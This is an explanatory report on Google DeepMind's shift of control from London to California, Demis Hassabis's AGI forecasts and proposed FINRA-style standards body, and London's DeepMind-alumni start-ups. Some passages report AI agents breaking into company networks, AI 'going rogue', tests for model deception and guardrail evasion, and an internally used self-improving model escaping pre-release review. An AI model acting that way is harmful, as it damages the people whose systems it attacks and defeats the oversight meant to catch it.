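# Tim Bradshaw's reporting on Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and London's AI labs

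## Who Tim Bradshaw is and what he has written about AI

Tim Bradshaw is the global technology correspondent of the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper, where he has worked since 2008. At the start of July 2026 he published a feature on the companies that former DeepMind staff have founded in London. DeepMind is the AI lab that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in the city in 2010 and that Google has owned since 2014. Bradshaw asked in the feature whether Britain's AI sector can be more than an outpost of the United States.

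He came to that question from the business side of technology. He started at the FT as digital media correspondent, covering Twitter and Facebook's early attempts to make money and new European start-ups such as Spotify. According to SXSW London's festival biography, *Tim Bradshaw*, he moved to San Francisco in 2012 as the paper's lead reporter on Apple and returned to London in 2018. In California he also covered Uber, Airbnb, self-driving cars and virtual reality. A second SXSW London biography also lists Snap and electric scooters, and Web Summit's *Tim Bradshaw* lists the influence of global investors such as SoftBank, the Japanese technology group.

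He now covers chips, AI infrastructure (data centres and the equipment inside them), video games and regulation, and contributes to the FT's podcasts and comment pages. None of the three biographies mentions DeepMind or AI research.

His articles of 2025 and 2026 fit that description. He has written about a proposed $100bn investment by the chip company Nvidia in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He has also written about Harry Nelis, an investor at the venture capital firm Accel, and European start-ups, and about the arrival of robotaxis in London. Three articles are a small sample, but it is natural to ask of each one who pays, who owns the result and which country gets the business.

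The Nvidia story also shows that the figures in AI reporting can be provisional. Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI needs, so the investment would have given a supplier a stake in its customer. News of the plan helped fuel a stock market rally. Two months later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, acknowledged that the deal was still unsigned, as Roytburg reported in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* (2025).

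In December 2025, Bradshaw and Will Douglas Heaven, who covers AI for MIT Technology Review, published an exchange on what the world will look like in 2030.

### Who covers DeepMind at the FT

Other journalists write much of the FT's reporting on DeepMind. The paper made Madhumita Murgia its first artificial intelligence editor and its lead correspondent on the subject, according to Press Gazette's *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech*. Her job was to cover the science and policy of AI as well as the companies, and to help the reporters in San Francisco, whose own stories kept involving AI. Murgia wrote the FT's 2023 article on DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, Google's own deep-learning team.

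In January 2025 the Financial Times hired Melissa Heikkilä from MIT Technology Review as a dedicated AI correspondent, according to Talking Biz News (*Financial Times hires Heikkilä as AI correspondent*). She has covered staff leaving Google DeepMind, including in *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman poaches three Google DeepMind former colleagues*. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Two of the three recruits had built a Google feature that turns documents into spoken discussions.

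It is unclear whether Bradshaw wrote the Financial Times' article on the sale of DeepMind, *Google buys UK artificial intelligence start-up* (2014). He was a plausible author, since he was covering Silicon Valley from San Francisco at the time. But the copy that has circulated since the weekend of the deal has no byline, so the article is credited here to the newspaper.

### DeepMind, its aim and its price

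Hassabis was a chess master at 13 and at 17 the lead programmer of Theme Park, a successful computer game. He later took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg. A profile in The Times Magazine presents these changes of direction as something he had planned. The Financial Times, in its report of the sale, said the three founders started the company in 2012, while City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* gave 2011. The company's own first accounts show that it started in 2010, since they begin on 23 September of that year.

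Hassabis described the mission in an interview with Fortune as "solving intelligence" and then using it to solve everything else. The usual name for the first half is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Hassabis uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so a program that only plays one game does not qualify, even if it plays better than any person.

DeepMind's early work was a small step towards generality. In a December 2013 conference paper, its researchers described an algorithm that learned to play Atari games such as Pong from only the pixels on the screen. The same method worked on several games, and nobody had programmed the rules of each one into it.

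The lab's main product today is Gemini, a family of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. A model that qualified two years ago probably no longer does. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of money, which is where DeepMind's work overlaps with Bradshaw's beat. In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced changes to the lab's teams in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, and Hassabis is now the lab's chairman.

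DeepMind had foreign investors well before Google bought it. They included American investor Peter Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, and Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing's Horizons Ventures. Elon Musk and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn held small stakes. Larry Wasserman, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, met the company in 2012 and wrote that its plan to build a thinking system had sounded crazy to him until Legg listed the billionaires who had invested. The company was also recruiting heavily in London. In one job advertisement, it asked readers whether they feared that the city's only work for clever programmers was in "soul-crushing finance".

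Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, before it had released a product. The FT reported a price of about £300m, or $500m, citing one unnamed person. A fortnight later, USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a notice from the Swiss university where Legg took his doctorate, gave the same dollar figure and cited the FT on the rival bidder. City A.M. reported £400m. At the exchange rate implied by the FT's figures, that is roughly $670m, close to the $650m in The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of a 2026 book about Hassabis. About £400m looks like the better figure, since the lower one seems to rest on one person speaking on the day. Either sum was modest for Google, which had paid $3.2bn earlier that month for Nest Labs, a maker of "smart home" devices.

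Facebook also wanted DeepMind. One of the FT's sources said that Google had moved "extremely quickly" to beat its rival, and USI reported that Google had offered better terms. Hassabis, however, told Fortune that he had turned down a higher offer from Facebook, now Meta. Both accounts can be true if the better terms were not about money, as The Spectator's account suggests. It says Google let Hassabis keep the headquarters in London and pursue more or less whatever he liked. He made $136m from the sale.

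City A.M. wrote at the time that DeepMind would stay in London but report to Jeff Dean, a senior engineer at Google, with oversight from Alan Eustace, a Google senior vice-president.

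## Who controls Google DeepMind, London or California

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and made Hassabis chief executive of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. One can read the merger as giving DeepMind's London leadership control of Google's AI work, or as bringing the London lab under Google's control.

The argument that London won rests on what Hassabis gained. Before 2023 he ran a research lab that had no authority over Google's products and competed with another team inside the company. Afterwards that team's researchers worked for him, and he was responsible for the models that Google's answer to ChatGPT would depend on. Big Technology's 2024 profile *Can Demis Hassabis Save Google?* described DeepMind as having ingested Google Brain. Many people who knew Hassabis told the profile's author that they hoped he would run Google itself next.

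The argument that DeepMind lost independence rests on the freedom Hassabis gave up in the merger. In a documentary, he said that the 2014 sale had allowed DeepMind to "run independently" and "not deal with products". After the merger, the lab's most urgent job was to build a product line and keep it ahead of competitors. A company can let a distant research group follow its own interests, but it is much less likely to give that freedom to the team that builds the model inside its search engine. DeepMind's more important role therefore gave Google a reason to control it more closely.

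The two readings differ on who allocates computing power, who sets product deadlines, and where the person with the final say works.

### Project Mario

Hassabis had spent years seeking more independence for DeepMind. When Google reorganised itself in 2015 under a new parent company, Alphabet, he wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within the group, as the self-driving car unit Waymo later did. People familiar with the talks said that senior executives, including Ruth Porat, opposed this because they considered AI too important to Google's strategy. The executives also thought that Waymo could expect outside customers, while DeepMind's only customer was Google. DeepMind's British accounts show that it took in more than $7.8bn over the five years to 2024, all of it from other parts of Alphabet.

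Hassabis kept trying, and at a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, he and other DeepMind leaders said they planned to break away. Under the plan, called Project Mario, DeepMind would have had a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Neither side could have won a majority without persuading at least two of the independents. Several people familiar with the effort said he was motivated by safety and believed that only a lab free of Google's profit motive could ensure AI was developed responsibly.

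The talks failed, so DeepMind never got a board that could refuse Google. Any authority Hassabis held after 2023 came from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, who could take it back.

### Why Google merged the two teams

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 using the transformer, a design that Google researchers had invented. Google had two AI teams but had not released such a product first. Training large language models takes a lot of computing power, and Big Technology explained that dividing it between two labs would have held both back. The teams also got on badly. One former DeepMind engineer recalled getting into trouble for working on a paper with someone from Google Brain.

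DeepMind's London lab got the job even though it had not foreseen the importance of language models. People inside DeepMind said the lab had not taken them seriously enough, perhaps because the models did not fit Hassabis's idea of how to reach AGI. He conceded that DeepMind could have done the engineering and scaling "harder and earlier".

*Google DeepMind*, a message to staff from Pichai and Hassabis, put Hassabis in charge of developing Google's most capable general AI systems. Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist and would head its most important technical projects in AI. The first of these, a series of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, became Gemini. The rest of Google Research stayed outside the new lab, under James Manyika.

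Dean, one of Gemini's two original technical leads, reported to Pichai rather than Hassabis even at the start. The arrangement therefore looks less London-led than Hassabis's title of chief executive suggests.

### Gemini before August 2026

In early 2024, during Gemini's first year, its image generator produced historically false pictures, including Nazis as people of colour, which Big Technology blamed largely on organisational dysfunction. By most expert accounts, though, the models matched OpenAI's, and Gemini 1.5 could take in an hour of video or the text of ten books at once. According to *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026), Hassabis demanded and won more control after the image episode. If so, London's authority was probably at its greatest then.

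But Hassabis did not use that authority to run Gemini day to day. He said in 2024 that he was still on the research side and did not sit in product meetings. *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) cites two people who said he had handed management of Gemini to his deputies shortly after getting it started in 2023.

The most important deputy was Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind since its early days. He started its deep-learning team and led the work on DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games. In June 2025 Pichai made him Google's chief AI architect to get Gemini into the company's products faster. Reuters (2025) reported that he would move from London to California, and that he would report to Pichai in the new job and keep reporting to Hassabis as the lab's chief technology officer. Four of Cai's sources said that in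 the following months Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in Gemini's direction, while some other DeepMind leaders lost influence.

For a while the results were excellent. Google's image editor, Nano Banana, brought 13 million new users to the Gemini app in four days in September 2025, and in November Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors. Then Anthropic and OpenAI moved ahead again. Google had planned to launch its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June 2026, but had not released it by August because internal tests showed that it still trailed rival models in areas such as coding.

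It is hard to argue for either city from this record. Hassabis was chief executive both when Gemini took the lead and when it fell behind. Kavukcuoglu also ran model development both times, since five of Cai's sources said he took it over more than a year before August 2026.

### The change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He still runs Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab, which he runs from Google's headquarters in Mountain View. He is responsible for the Gemini models, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams, according to the letters quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

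Pichai did not appoint a new chief executive. Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice-president of Google, reports to Pichai and no longer has a second boss in London. In *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that losing the chief executive post meant losing some of the lab's independence. One of them called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". The next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several non-technical teams would move out of DeepMind and into Google's corporate structure.

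Dean left Google on the day of the announcement, after 27 years there. He went with Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's other original technical lead, and two other senior researchers to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Google is an investor. Dean told the New York Times that a team outside a public company can make decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Hassabis had once made a similar argument for Project Mario. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) described the changes as the biggest overhaul of AI executives since OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023. Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the day of the announcement.

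The FT gave the most direct account of who had gained influence. Citing a dozen people familiar with Google, it reported that the company was moving control of its AI work from London back to Silicon Valley and that the overhaul cemented the influence of Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder. It also said that Kavukcuoglu now leads Gemini's development from a desk beside Brin's. The excerpt in OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside* has no byline, so this report credits the article to the newspaper and not to Bradshaw.

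Other reporting supports the claim about Brin, who had stepped back from daily work in late 2019. Fortune (2026) reported that by 2023 he was going into the office three or four times a week, and that in February 2025 he advised staff to come in at least five times a week and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" for productivity. In April 2026, as Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, he told hundreds of employees that the lab had to move faster. He holds no executive title, but one of Cai's sources said he relies on the implicit power of a co-founder. Another said he backed Kavukcuoglu.

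Hassabis had publicly called Brin's return "fantastic" earlier in the year. We can learn little from that, since he could hardly have said anything else in public.

### Why Hassabis stepped back

Hassabis says he wanted to do something else. He wrote to staff that AGI was close and that he needed "time and space to focus on the big picture". He had said much the same in 2024, at the height of his power, when he told Big Technology that management was "not my passion" and that he always tried to favour the research and the science. His explanation may therefore be more than the sort of thing people often say when they lose a job.

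Hassabis had also been handing Gemini to others almost since it began, and in his farewell letter he wrote that the models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while". The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn carried a long summary of the FT's reporting, 鲍's *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出*. In it, a friend describes Hassabis as relieved and looking forward to the new role, which spares him a move to America and leaves more time for Isomorphic. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, sympathised, having made a similar change in 2018.

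The other explanation is that the lab was in trouble and Google's leaders had lost patience. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and three engineers told Nolan this was because the company had not prioritised coding enough. Staff were also fighting management in public over defence contracts.

Important people were also leaving. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, the lab's system for predicting protein shapes, went to Anthropic. So did his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel. Those three worked in London, where employees described a "background pressure" of things moving to Mountain View. After the announcement, a former DeepMind executive at a rival company told the FT that several of the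 lab's staff had been in touch about leaving.

According to the FT's sources, Google's leaders were frustrated that Hassabis paid too little attention to making money. One cause was his decision to give AlphaFold away, which greatly helped scientists but earned Google very little. Former employees also said he did not prioritise a project to use AI in financial trading, which had begun with talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, and the project faded away. His allies at Google deny that he neglected the business. One person close to the company also disputed the FT's account of tension, pointing out that Hassabis had led the original launch of Gemini.

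The delays alone are a poor explanation. If Pichai had wanted to punish someone for a late model, he would hardly have promoted the man who had been running its development for more than a year. Hassabis's wish to do science better explains why he was willing to go, but not why nobody inherited his title or why teams moved into Google's corporate structure in the same week. The likeliest account seems to be that Hassabis wanted to leave the job and Google wanted more control, though nearly all the evidence about Google's motives comes from anonymous sources.

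### Chips, deadlines and the final say

Google has always owned the computing power, which is the strongest evidence that London was never in charge. The lab trains its models on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs but does not have enough of. Google's cloud division wants the same chips for its customers. One of Cai's sources said the division's leaders expect Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over the chips. Brin has pushed resources towards work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help.

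Shortages also caused trouble within the lab. Two people said coding had received too little computing power because the supply was limited and Gemini's many project leaders disagreed. The model later fell behind in coding. Competition for chips continued after the merger, even though they were no longer divided between two labs.

It is less clear who sets the deadlines. Brin urged the lab to go faster, but four of Cai's sources said Google's bureaucracy made the lab release models more slowly than its rivals. The lab also held back Gemini 3.5 Pro when tests went badly, so pressure from above did not determine every launch date. Since August, Kavukcuoglu has been in charge of both the models and the app that depends on them, so there are fewer people to argue with about when something is ready.

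Google disputes that power has shifted to Mountain View. A spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. That may be true, and many of the lab's researchers may notice little change in their daily work. But by Google's own account, DeepMind's top decision-maker is in California. A spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu, who works there, will have the final say on major decisions for the lab.

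London had real authority between 2023 and 2025, when Hassabis could demand more control and get it. But that authority depended on Pichai's support and on Hassabis's interest in using it, and both seem to have weakened well before he changed jobs.

### Gemini 4 and the months since

The lab has recovered much of its technical standing since August. Google released Gemini 4 in the autumn, and it is among the strongest publicly available models, alongside those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

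Kavukcuoglu cannot credit all of this to the new arrangement. Hassabis mentioned Gemini 4 by name in his letter of 5 August, so work on it was under way before he stepped back.

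## What Hassabis says about the arrival and risks of AGI

Hassabis told staff that AGI was close when he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026. He has publicly forecast its arrival since at least 2023. He has made these forecasts, and warned of AGI's risks, on stage, to other journalists and in his own essay, and none of these statements can be confirmed as Bradshaw's reporting.

### The forecasts from 2023 to 2026

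In May 2023, a few weeks after Google merged its two labs, Hassabis told a Wall Street Journal conference that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, quotes him defining AGI only as "very capable, very general systems", a much looser definition than the one he uses now.

Two years later, he put the chance of AGI within five to ten years at 50%, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025). He also told Wired that AGI should bring an era in which people colonise the galaxy, and that this would begin in 2030, the earliest year in his range for AGI itself.

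In early 2026, Hassabis still expected AGI to take at least five to ten years, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, which reported on his interview with Big Technology. Some of the necessary research had not succeeded. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, "has not been cracked yet".

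His tone changed in the spring. In April he said AGI was very likely within five years and that computing power was the main bottleneck, according to the Shanghai news site The Paper. In May, at Google's developer conference, he said people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity". In a conversation at Stanford University that week, which McDowell (2026) published, he said that by the singularity he meant the new era AGI would bring, and that he expected AGI in 2030, plus or minus a year.

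In July Hassabis wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* gives essentially the same definition. In his most recent forecast, in a Wall Street Journal magazine profile in October, he expected AGI within two to three years. He said "It's soon" and that he was "updating nearer and nearer."

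| Date | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A few years, maybe within a decade | By 2033 |
| June 2025 | 50% chance within five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| Early 2026 | Five to ten years at the earliest | 2031–2036 or later |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

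Until early 2026, Hassabis's predicted date for AGI was not getting any closer. He kept saying up to ten years, so the far end of his range slipped from 2033 to 2036. Then the date moved several years closer within a few months. In October he said AGI was two to three years away, which is a smaller change since May than it sounds. His May forecast would by then have meant about two to five years, so he mostly dropped the later years.

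These comparisons are rough, because only the 2025 forecast came with a probability. Kanchwala also notes that news outlets disagree about what Hassabis said earlier in 2026. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, reports that by the start of the year he was saying AGI was three to five years away, which would make the jump in the spring much smaller.

At Stanford, Hassabis said he was confident because AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software, had become useful in people's work, and because several technologies he had expected later were arriving together. He had told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that making models larger still brought "very substantial" returns, though somewhat smaller than before, according to the transcript on Versolexis. The Paper cites progress at Isomorphic Labs as evidence for the October forecast. This seems weak evidence, since Hassabis himself describes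 AlphaFold, which Isomorphic's work builds on, as a specialised system.

### The 1911 test

Hassabis's definition is demanding because one serious gap in a system's abilities is enough to disqualify it. He has proposed what he calls the Einstein test, in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

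The training data of a model built on today's internet includes hundreds of textbooks that explain general relativity, so the model's ability to explain the theory proves little. With a 1911 cut-off, the model would have the material Einstein worked from but not the theory itself. Einstein had published special relativity by then and had realised that gravity and acceleration feel the same to someone in a closed box. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's laws. It still took Einstein four more years to conclude that matter curves space and time. The system would have to connect these findings without being told that there was a theory to find, which demands more than solving a problem someone else has stated, however hard.

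程 describes another version of the test, with a cut-off of 1901, in which the system must produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, judged in June that models of the time would probably fail to rediscover relativity from the evidence Einstein had.

The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than frontier models are now trained on, so a system might fail for lack of data. Almost every human would fail too, because Hassabis is asking for what the best human minds have done, which is much more than "human-level" usually suggests.

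Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg sets a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", which is a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) that in November 2026 he put the chance of it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Legg could be right about 2027 and Hassabis about 2029, because Minimal AGI doesn't require abilities a typical person lacks, such as being able to discover general relativity. Anyone quoting a date for AGI from Google DeepMind therefore needs to say whose definition it uses.

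### Text, code and the physical world

Hassabis also thinks AGI needs more than language. At the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June 2026, Reed Albergotti of Semafor asked him whether the path to AGI ran through text-based models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which might soon improve themselves. Hassabis replied that for a full AGI "you need to be able to also understand the physical world around you", according to the transcript, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google’s Still Winning AI Talent* (2026).

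Albergotti said he would take that as a no. A Chinese account of the interview, AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026), went further, claiming Hassabis argued that self-improvement through text and code alone cannot produce AGI. He actually made a weaker claim about what a finished AGI must be able to do. A model that only writes code might still help build the part that understands the physical world. Hassabis also doesn't dismiss self-improvement. "All the leading labs are quite focused on that," he said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), adding that coding agents were already making engineers much more productive.

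His argument has some appeal, because Einstein imagined riding on trains that travelled near the speed of light, and a system that knows only text may have no equivalent. But Hassabis has underestimated text before. He told the Stanford audience that the power of language models was probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years, because they had learned so much from the internet without acting in the world. He now suspects that the people who rate the models' answers pass on some of their own experience.

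### What he fears

Hassabis has two main worries. One is that "bad actors", from individuals to nation states, will use AI for harmful purposes. The other is AI going rogue, as ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) put it when introducing a video of him.

He expects trouble before AGI arrives. In July 2026 he said that within 18 months open-source models could have today's hacking abilities, along with much more serious biological and nuclear ones, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). That period ends in January 2028, before any of his dates for AGI. Anyone can copy an open-source model, so no government could recall it.

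By October, AI agents had broken into the networks of companies including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hassabis told a summit in Dublin that these were "early warning shots", The News International reported in *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He thought the damage had been small only because the systems were still fairly weak.

Hassabis blames much of the danger on competition. Every lab would prefer a careful industry, but a lab that spends longer on safety loses ground to one that doesn't. He calls this a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each party has a reason to do what leaves them all worse off. He said at Stanford that if he could have waved a magic wand, scientists would have built AGI together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it had taken perhaps ten years longer.

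Hassabis is much vaguer about how likely a catastrophe is. In his July essay he wrote only that "even the experts disagree". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, complained that the disagreement is over whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5% or at least 50%.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Hassabis wrote *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* mainly to call on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that is funded by the securities industry and regulates American brokers. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

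The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above the thresholds would count as frontier-class, whether open or closed and regardless of its country of origin. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models for up to 30 days of review before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market.

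The tests would cover hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to get round safety guardrails. The body would update them perhaps every quarter. It would develop them with the labs at first and later write its own secret ones, so that labs could not train their models to pass. If things became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026, with a majority of independent members on its board. He had already briefed the Trump administration, which in June had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a government agency, like the one that regulates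 American aviation, with the power to block unsafe models.

Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed the plan, but others thought it too weak. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, warned that an industry-funded body could end up serving the labs, and pointed out that the SEC oversees even FINRA. The independent board, the secret tests and the federal oversight that Hassabis wants partly address this concern, but the labs would still provide most of the money and help write the first tests.

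Soares objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. That is a little unfair, since under the mandatory version the developer could not release such a model in the United States. Aaron Scher doubted that the body could verify or enforce a slowdown, and the essay contains no mechanism for either. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, rejected giving the industry regulatory power at all. By contrast, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, argued that AI is like other software and that existing laws are enough.

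The writer Eli Tyre asked about a model that a lab never releases but uses to build more powerful ones. The review Hassabis proposes starts before a release, so it would seem to miss such a model. This is the most damaging objection, because Hassabis lists control of self-improving systems among the risks, and a lab would probably use such a system internally first.

In October Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", which Kanchwala found hard to reconcile with the warning Hassabis had given in Dublin a week earlier. The two are compatible if he objects to fixed rules and wants tests that change quickly. He took that position in Dublin, where he backed an international standards body whose certification would keep pace with the technology. However, he had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists urged similar limits, according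 to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site relaying Reuters.

### The military contract

Hassabis's critics say he does not act on his own warnings, and their best evidence concerns weapons. In 2018 he, Jeff Dean and DeepMind signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. Google's AI principles of that year also ruled out work on weapons and surveillance. Google dropped those exclusions in 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. By April 2025 the company was selling AI to the American and Israeli militaries, and TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* asked him whether he had compromised to pursue his life's goal.

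In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over the contract, which he said had no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying. Turner had organised a petition asking Dean to fight the deal, and more than 250 of the lab's employees signed it. He had also proposed a body to review military uses and written directly to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Turner says they did not act on the proposal before Google signed.

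Hassabis maintains that "nothing's changed about our principles". The 2025 post defended the new policy by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with their governments on national security. That is a serious argument for changing a principle, but it doesn't support his claim that nothing changed.

Hassabis has a better case on other points. He spent years trying to win DeepMind a board that Google could not control, and his standards body would bind his own lab. He may also have been unable to stop the Pentagon deal, because Pichai had final authority. After the attempt at independence failed, Hassabis decided to rely on trust inside Google. The machine learning researcher Andreas Kirsch quotes him as saying that "safety isn't about governance structures", and sees the Pentagon deal as the test of that decision.

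The prisoners' dilemma is a fair defence of a lab that keeps releasing models while its leader warns about the race. It is a weaker defence of the contract, because Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use even when the Pentagon threatened the company.

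## London as an AI centre or an American outpost

Bradshaw published "How the DeepMind mafia brought the AI boom to London" about five weeks before Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. The "mafia" are former DeepMind staff who have started their own companies. The name comes from the "PayPal mafia", early employees of the payments company who later founded YouTube, LinkedIn and other businesses. Matt Clifford, an investor who has advised the British government on AI, coined a more polite term, the "DeepMind diaspora".

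In the feature, Bradshaw reports that many people credit London's AI boom to Hassabis's refusal to move DeepMind to the United States, and that billions are flowing to companies founded by DeepMind alumni. But he observes that none of Hassabis's former lieutenants is building a homegrown UK frontier model. If he is right, London has the people and the money, but Britain still depends on other countries for the most capable AI.

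### Did Hassabis bring the boom to London?

At a London event that Ahmed (2026) covered in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, Hassabis explained why he had stayed in the city. He said there was "a bit of an underdog" in him and that he wanted to show what Britain could do. His main reason was that he knew London had talented people whom American companies were overlooking, so DeepMind would have no competition for them for four or five years. He also thinks the people making AI shouldn't all come from "20 square miles of the U.S."

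MoneyWeek's *London's King's Cross* makes a stronger claim, that Hassabis made staying in London "forever" a condition of the sale to Google. If so, Google has technically kept the agreement, since the lab is still in London and only its top job has moved to California. The magazine also explains how one decision could have such large effects. Skilled workers attract investors, whose money attracts more skilled workers, until the cluster sustains itself.

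*The new Square Mile*, a newsletter article from the week of the feature, points out a problem with this story. Google acquired its King's Cross site in 2013, a year before it bought DeepMind. The area's redevelopment had started in the 2000s, and the newsletter argues that the completion of High Speed 1, the railway to the Channel Tunnel, probably had the biggest effect. John Gapper's *King's Cross is the Silicon Roundabout of AI*, in the Financial Times, also dates the revival to 2007, when the Eurostar terminus moved to St Pancras. Rebuilding the district cost £3bn.

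This explains the buildings well, but is less convincing about why AI companies moved into them. Stratford, in east London, is on the same railway line and had its own huge redevelopment for the 2012 Olympics, yet OpenAI and Anthropic chose the area around King's Cross. DeepMind moved there in 2016, and AI start-ups soon followed, according to a TechCrunch report that InternetUA translated. James Lo, whose start-up Ethos AI has an office overlooking the station, told the newsletter, "All the talent is here – DeepMind, Meta, everybody's here."

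Some companies came to the area for reasons other than DeepMind. Wayve, which makes software for self-driving cars, arrived in 2018 because it needed an office with room for a garage. University College London (UCL) is also nearby. AI companies probably gathered in this part of London because of the railway and the redevelopment, but DeepMind was a large part of the reason there were so many of them.

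### The alumni companies

By the time of the feature, three London companies with founders from DeepMind had raised about $1.8bn between them. The largest is Ineffable Intelligence. Its founder, David Silver, was DeepMind's head of reinforcement learning and became a director of Ineffable in January 2026, after leaving the lab. The second, Recursive Superintelligence, wants AI systems to improve themselves without human intervention, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). One of its founders, Tim Rocktäschel, is a UCL professor who used to work at Google DeepMind. The third, Inherent, is building a system to work with people on hard scientific problems, according to Tech.eu's *London-based AI lab Inherent emerges from stealth with $50m raise* (2026).

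A fourth company was being set up by August. *The New Frontier* (2026), a newsletter from the property firm Knight Frank, reported that Jack Parker-Holder was starting a London lab with six other researchers from Google DeepMind. He had led work there on world models (AI simulations of an environment).

| Company | Money raised | Lead investors | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1bn | Sequoia, Lightspeed | A system that learns from its own experience |
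| Recursive Superintelligence | $650m | GV (Google's venture arm), Greycroft | AI that improves itself |
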